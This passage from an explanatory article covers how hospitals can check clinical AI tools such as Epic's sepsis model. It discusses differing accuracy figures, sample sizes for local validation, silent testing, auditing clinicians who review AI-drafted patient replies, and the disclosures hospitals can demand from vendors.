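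The team got an area under the curve of 0.63 when it counted each stay once. When it tested whether each score predicted sepsis within a set period, from 4 to 24 hours, the figure was between 0.72 and 0.76. The range on Epic's fact sheet starts at 0.76, so much of the gap may come from different counting methods, in addition to the different definitions of sepsis. If a card gives an area under the curve without stating the unit and the time period, readers can't tell whether the counting method explains such a gap.

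The study covered one academic hospital. The researchers couldn't establish why the model missed so many patients because they didn't have its formula and training data.

Epic has since changed both the label and the type of model, and the hospitals in the 2026 study had tuned the second version on their own patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the second version's alerts were correct. The first version caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The second version seems to find nearly twice the share of cases without a higher proportion of false alarms, although the two studies used different hospitals and different definitions. The 2021 result is not a good reason for a committee to reject the new version, but an untuned copy may not do as well as the copies in the 2026 study.

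### Testing on local patients

Many hospitals do not report testing their tools this way. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% said they had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had done so for bias. These figures are self-reported and don't show how careful the evaluations were, so a two-year study with a fixed definition of sepsis and an afternoon's review of 30 charts could both count.

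Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built their own, belonged to a larger system or had high operating margins. Other hospitals are therefore less likely to check a vendor's model card, though they probably depend on it most.

A hospital should test a sepsis alert silently, without showing it to staff, because treatment prompted by the alert can make it look less accurate. If a nurse sees the alert and the patient gets antibiotics early, that patient may never become sick enough to meet the definition of sepsis, and an evaluator would then count a useful alert as a false alarm.

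The difficulty for a small hospital is the number of cases. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

patients with sepsis. If the sensitivity is about 80%, this gives 246 patients for a margin of 5 percentage points and 61 for a margin of 10. A hospital that admits 300 patients a month, 5% of whom have sepsis, sees 15 cases a month. It would need about four months for the rougher estimate and more than sixteen for the better one, by which time the vendor may have released a new version. Separate figures for patients over 80 would take longer still.

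The hospital can save time by testing the software on old records, provided the software uses only what staff had entered by the time of each prediction. Otherwise it might use a diagnosis that a doctor added after the patient went home. Small hospitals with similar patients and the same software could also pool their results. They would lose some local detail, but a pooled figure from five neighboring hospitals is probably a better guide than one from a university hospital in another state.

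A hospital that uses an assistant to draft replies to patients needs to test its reviewers as well as the tool, because no disclosure about the model can show how often the hospital's own staff miss errors. Suppose clinicians grade 500 drafts and find four with dangerous errors, a rate of 0.8%. The hospital then plants dangerous errors in 50 practice drafts that no patient will receive, mixes them with ordinary ones, and asks busy clinicians to review them as usual. If they catch 40 of the 50, they miss 20%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.16%, or 16 dangerous replies reaching patients for every 10,000 sent. This estimate is rough, since both samples are small and people may review more carefully in an exercise.

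Testing also has to continue after the tool goes live. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from WISeR, a US government pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the total to 84%, so they approved at least 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This shows how much the final decisions depended on human review, although the AI was not necessarily wrong each time, because the reviewers could have had more documents or been too generous. The public learned this only because the government kept records and a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, obtained them through a lawsuit. A hospital can keep the same kind of record by logging which alerts its staff override and what happened to those patients.

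Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes on the federal list into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. This is good advice, but the list has gaps. A hospital should add the exact definition of the label, the full list of inputs, the number of sick patients in each test group and the right to run the tool silently before paying for it. The silent run matters most because it lets the hospital check whether the tool works.

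The table shows which questions a hospital can answer from each kind of disclosure, if the disclosure is true, and which it can answer only with its own data.

| Disclosure | A clinician can settle | A hospital committee can settle | Needs local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Did the model learn from patients like this one? | Did the tests include enough sick patients from each group we treat? | Does the tool work for our patients in those groups? |
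| Algorithmic | Does the score rely on a value that is wrong or missing for this patient? | Does the tool use race or insurance, and is this the version the vendor tested? | Does our record system send every input, in the right units? |
| Process | Does a high score mean what I need to know, such as illness and not cost? | Why did the developer choose this label and this threshold? | How many alerts would the threshold cause here, and how many would come before treatment? |
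| Outcome | Is the fact behind this alert correct? | What will staff see with each output? | Do our staff make better decisions when they see it? |
| Measured performance | How often were alerts right where others tested them? | Is the tool promising enough to be worth testing here? | How many cases would it catch that our staff now miss? |
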